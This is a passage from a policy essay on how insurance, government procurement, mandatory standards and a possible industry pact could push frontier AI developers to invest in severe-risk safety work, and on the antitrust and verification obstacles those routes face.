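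**Insurance** could turn a distant risk into an annual premium. But insurers set premiums using past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes. Some are becoming reluctant to cover even ordinary AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Compulsory insurance has worked for nuclear power, but the American system provides only about $16 billion per accident, less than 1% of the harm in the example above.

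Procurement can make work on severe risks a requirement. If a government bought only from developers that passed an independent safety test, passing would be worth as much as the contracts. But buyers mostly protect their own interests. In January 2026 Hegseth instructed his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and Anthropic's experience shows that this pushes developers away from setting their own limits on use.

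**Common standards** deal most directly with the fear of falling behind. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writes for OpenAI that strong safeguards are part of what widespread adoption requires, but also that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He wants mandatory national rules for the handful of companies at the frontier. A company that expected safety to give it a lasting edge would have little reason to want its rivals forced to match it. So the request suggests that OpenAI sees severe-risk work as a cost that it would like everyone to bear. (A cynic would add that established companies often like rules that newcomers will find hard to meet. Lehane's proposal exempts start-ups, at least until they reach the frontier.)

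Developers could also agree among themselves on safety standards. Altman said the industry needed to put competition aside and hinted at a plan, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026). In late November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability limits. OpenAI said its summer pause had hurt it competitively and argued that a developer holding back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

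An industry-wide deal to slow down will be hard to reach. It could break antitrust law, as Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* points out, because rivals that agree to hold back products look a lot like a cartel. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* expects OpenAI to have difficulty getting every frontier developer to agree. A government could grant an exemption or impose the rule itself, but a national rule would not bind developers in other countries. OpenAI's proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit would be or what evidence would let a developer past it. Until someone outside the companies can check that evidence and order a stop, each developer will have to trust rivals that have billions of dollars to gain by going first.
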